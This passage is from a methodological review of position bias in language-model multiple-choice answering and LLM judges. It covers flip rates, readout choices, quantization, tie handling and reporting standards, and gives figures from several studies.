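| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 3.1% | 15 of 29 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 6.2% | 32 of about 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 25.0% | 129 of 382 |
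| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 29.7% | 158 of 449 |

The two small models corrected about a third of their errors, and the others corrected between a sixth and a half. The frontier models made fewer errors, but their errors were not clearly more stable.

Steady accuracy doesn't rule out a position preference either. Model Y's accuracy would also be steady, because a shuffle moves some correct answers to A and about as many away from it. With five options, 9.6% of all questions go from right to wrong and 9.6% go from wrong to right. The changes are symmetrical even though this model never guesses at random.

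Ku's better evidence is that no model's choice of letters differed significantly from an even spread. With 1,037 questions, the significance test would usually detect a letter chosen 25% of the time instead of 20%, so the small models probably had no strong preference for one letter across the whole question set. The result means little for GPT-5 because Tamba's ceiling effect applies here too. Even if all 12 of GPT-5's errors had been on the same letter, that letter's share would have risen by only about one percentage point.

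Chance could explain most of the changes in the small models' results. Ku also drew five answers to each question with the options in a fixed order, and the 7B model gave the same answer all five times on only 35% of questions. If it was right half the time on the other 65%, two runs with the same option order would differ in correctness on about 32% of questions, slightly more than the 29.7% that changed after the shuffle. Frontier models' errors also vary between runs, and a majority vote over GPT-5's five answers corrected 18 of the 28 errors in its first answers. The study is good evidence that shuffling the options hardly affects a frontier model's LSAT score, but we can't use it to rank the models by position preference.

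### Settings that can reverse a comparison

How an experimenter reads a model's answer can change the result more than the choice of model. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) used small open models as judges, asking them to compare two answers and reply with a single character. They read each verdict in two ways. A forced readout scored the two verdict symbols as possible first tokens and took the higher-scoring one, even if the judge would have started with another word. The other readout let the judge write freely and then extracted its conclusion from the text.

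On 924 pairs, three Qwen3 judges would not have started their response with a verdict in either order. The forced readout gave a different winner after the answers were swapped on 829 of these pairs (89.7%), compared with 47.5% for the judges' written verdicts. It chose the first slot in both orders on 827 of those 829 pairs, so forcing an immediate verdict produced a strong preference for the first answer.

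Some models start with a verdict far more often than others, which affects comparisons between them. On JudgeBench, Llama-3.1-8B started with a verdict in both orders on 99.8% of pairs, and Qwen3-8B on 50.6%. With the forced readout, Qwen3-8B had a flip rate of 73.1% and Llama-3.1-8B 58.2%. When Villuri and colleagues used the written answer wherever a judge didn't start with a verdict, Llama-3.1-8B's flip rate stayed at 58.2% and Qwen3-8B's fell to 51.1%, making Qwen3-8B the more stable of the two. Across all the judges, such changes in rank were not reliable when the researchers resampled the data, so this pair doesn't establish a general rule.

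The two readouts differed in accuracy by less than a percentage point in seven of ten conditions, so accuracy would not have revealed the problem. Replacing the symbols X and Y with 1 and 2 raised Qwen3-8B's flip rate from 73.1% to 90.5% with the forced readout, and from 51.1% to 78.3% with the mixed one.

Comparisons across models also need a rule for handling ties. Lukassen and colleagues found that three of their typed decision models always return the first option when the probabilities are exactly 50/50. If many comparisons are tied, this default alone can look like a preference for the first position. Moving the same text into a different request format changed 4.5% to 5.5% of the typical model's verdicts, about as many as some position effects did.

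Reasoning before answering is harder to match across models because some services don't let users turn it off. *Reliability without Validity* lists seven models whose reasoning the researchers suppressed, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the lowest position bias, isn't on the list, and Ku notes that its service doesn't let users turn reasoning off. It may have reasoned while those seven could not. More reasoning doesn't always reduce position bias. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, the chi-squared statistic for GPT-OSS-20B's position bias on a set of stories fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high.

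The same study shows why the number of options should match. Its judges picked a score from a list of two, three, five or nine scores. The study used Cramér's V to measure how unevenly the chosen positions were spread, where 0 is an even spread and 1 means a judge always picks the same position. GPT-OSS-20B was slightly more biased than Gemma-3-12B with five scores (0.080 against 0.069) but far less biased with nine (0.036 against 0.158). The nine-score test used only two of the four datasets, which may account for part of the change.

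Examples in the prompt can strengthen or weaken a model's position preference. Five solved examples greatly increased the placement range of Qwen3-1.7B when it answered directly. In the rubric study, adding two worked reference points reduced the average strength of the position preference by a third, while telling the judges to ignore the order of the options reduced it by only 1%. The explanation suggested earlier was an uneven spread of correct letters in the examples, but Li and colleagues concluded that an even spread was responsible. Repeating the test with the correct letters in the examples rearranged would help settle the question.

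Results can also differ because of random sampling. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which language models chose between pairs of texts. GPT-3.5 judged the same set of film summaries twice on the same day, choosing the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other. Someone who had only one of these runs could therefore report either a strong preference for the second position or no preference, depending on the run.

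### The same model at lower precision

Numerical precision is easy to overlook because a compressed model usually keeps its name. When Khan and colleagues compressed Qwen3-0.6B from 16 bits to 4, its slot skew (the distance of its answers from an even spread) rose from 0.15 to 0.53, and its placement range rose from 28 points to 76. Its favoured slot changed from D, which had received 40% of the answers, to A. In Qwen3-1.7B, the skew rose only from 0.07 to 0.12, but the favoured slot changed from A to B.

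Compression also lowered accuracy, so Khan and colleagues estimated how much of the change a loss of accuracy would produce by itself. They took the 16-bit answers and calculated what would happen if a share r of them, chosen independently in each order, became uniform random guesses. To bring the accuracy of the small model down from 49.4% to 35.1%, r has to be

(49.4 − 35.1) / (49.4 − 25) = 0.59.

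A pair of answers stays untouched with probability (1 − r)² and otherwise differs three times in four, so the expected flip rate between two orders is

0.41² × 0.416 + (1 − 0.41²) × 0.75 = 0.69.

The random guesses spread evenly, so the skew should shrink to 0.41 × 0.146 = 0.06.

| Qwen3-0.6B at 4 bits | Expected from lost accuracy | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate between two orders | 0.69 | 0.64 |
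| Slot skew | 0.06 | 0.53 |

Lost accuracy can therefore explain the extra flips but not the skew. The test for flips is weak, because real models often repeat the same wrong option and so flip less than random guessers. The result for the skew is much clearer. The same calculation could also compare two different models.

It is less certain that rounding the weights was the cause. When Khan and colleagues instead added random noise of the same strength, the skew was 0.15 with one draw of noise and 0.37 with another. Damage to the weights can evidently create a position preference, but its size depends on the specific damage. Khan and colleagues also used the simplest compression method, and better methods lose less accuracy at 4 bits. At 6 bits, neither model lost accuracy, and the skew was slightly lower than at 16 bits. A comparison should therefore state the precision and compression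 method, and ideally test both models at 16 bits.

### Differences in direction and size

Models favour different positions even with identical settings. The rubric study balanced its orderings, so a judge with no position preference would choose each of the five positions 20% of the time. The table shows how often each position was chosen when rating news summaries. The last column gives the strength of the position preference across four datasets, measured as the standard deviation of the fitted slot scores, which correspond to the b values in the earlier formula.

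| Judge | Chose first position | Chose last position | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.26 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.52 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.72 |

The larger model had the weaker preference in the GPT-OSS family and the stronger one in the Gemma family, which is more evidence that the preference does not simply grow or shrink with model size. Averaging the direction of the preference across models would also be misleading, because GPT-OSS-20B's preference for the first position would partly cancel Gemma-3-27B's preference for the last. *Beyond Early-Token Bias* (2025) concludes that, in document search, ordering documents to suit models that favour early text can harm the performance of a model that favours late text.

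A judge with almost no overall position preference can still be affected by the order of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B chose the positions nearly evenly, but using balanced orders instead of one fixed order changed its top-rated answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, depending on the dataset. Some of these changes may come from ties, because a single order gives whole-number scores, which tie more often than averages over ten orders.

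*Reliability without Validity* compares more models, 21 judges in all, but does not report which slot each one prefers. Its measure, |P(A wins) − 0.5|, is how far the share of verdicts for the first slot is from one half when every pair appears in both orders. On MT-Bench, this ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Closely related models could differ greatly, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, far above Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models were not always better, as GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and the much older GPT-4o-mini scored 0.047.

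Like other pooled measures, this score doesn't show changes that cancel out. GPT-4o-mini scored close to Claude Haiku 4.5's 0.041 but changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs.

Ties may also distort the measure. If a judge always names a winner, each pair whose winner stays the same when the answers are swapped gives one verdict to each slot, so the score can't exceed half the flip rate. Llama 3.3 70B had a flip rate of 7.7% on MT-Bench, which limits the score to 0.039, yet its reported score is 0.057. Either the two figures come from different pairs or ties lowered the share of wins for the first slot. A judge with no position preference that declares a tie in 10% of its verdicts would still score 0.05, because it would pick the first slot 45% of the time.

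### When a ranking by accuracy is safe

A study that compares only accuracy also has to consider the order of the answer options, since about 15% of model pairs swapped ranks between rotations in the tests by Ok and colleagues. Flip rates help identify which rankings could change. As explained earlier, a model's accuracy can't differ between two rotations by more than its flip rate, so if one model leads another in one rotation by more than the sum of their flip rates, it must lead in every rotation.

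Suppose Model P scores 82% with a flip rate of 5%, and Model Q scores 70% with a flip rate of 6%. P's lead of 12 points exceeds the sum of the flip rates, 11 points, so rotation can't reverse it. If Q's flip rate were 15%, the sum would be 20 points. Rotation could then reverse the lead, and the experimenter would have to compare the models' accuracies in each rotation.

Correcting for a letter preference doesn't necessarily make a ranking more reliable. Ok and colleagues found that the share of reversed pairs stayed at 15.4% after PriDe and fell to 10.6% after the reversal product. PriDe left the flip rates almost unchanged, so about as many questions could move a model up or down in the ranking.

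### What to report

Several of these papers recommend reporting standards. *Reliability without Validity* asks for results from both orders, at least three repeated runs and at least two benchmarks. Villuri and colleagues ask for the readout and for how often a judge starts with a valid verdict. Ok and colleagues ask for the flip rate, the positional skew and accuracy together. Combined with the controls above, they give this checklist:

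- the model version, numerical precision and reasoning setting
- the full prompt, its language, the labels, the number of options and the letters of the correct answers in any examples
- the readout, the treatment of ties and unreadable replies, and how often the model would have started with a valid label
- the orderings, the number of questions and the number of runs per ordering
- accuracy averaged over the orderings, and accuracy with the correct item in each slot
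- the flip rate, next to the rate at which answers change when one ordering runs the same number of times
- the share of the flipping questions' answers on each slot, so that readers can see the direction of any preference
- an interval for the difference between the models, from resampling whole questions
- a comparison at similar accuracy, as well as one on shared questions

Suppose model P reasons at length and scores 96% on MMLU, with a placement range of 1.5 points. Model Q, a 4-bit copy that answers with its most probable letter, scores 70% with a range of 12 points. These results wouldn't show that P has the weaker position preference, because the models differ in accuracy, reasoning, readout and precision, and any of these could have produced the difference in range.

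For a sound comparison of P and Q, the experimenter runs both models at 16 bits, without reasoning, and reads the final letter of each reply. Each model answers the shared MMLU questions, then 1,000 questions of a difficulty at which it scored about 70% in a pilot. On the second set, rotating the options through four orders changes P's answer on 30% of questions and Q's on 31%. Repeating a single order four times changes 12% of P's answers and 11% of Q's. On the questions where rotation changes the answer, P chooses A 26% of the time and Q 50%, and the interval for that difference excludes zero. The experimenter can report that, at this level of accuracy, order affects about the same share of answers in both models, and that Q leans more strongly towards A with this prompt.
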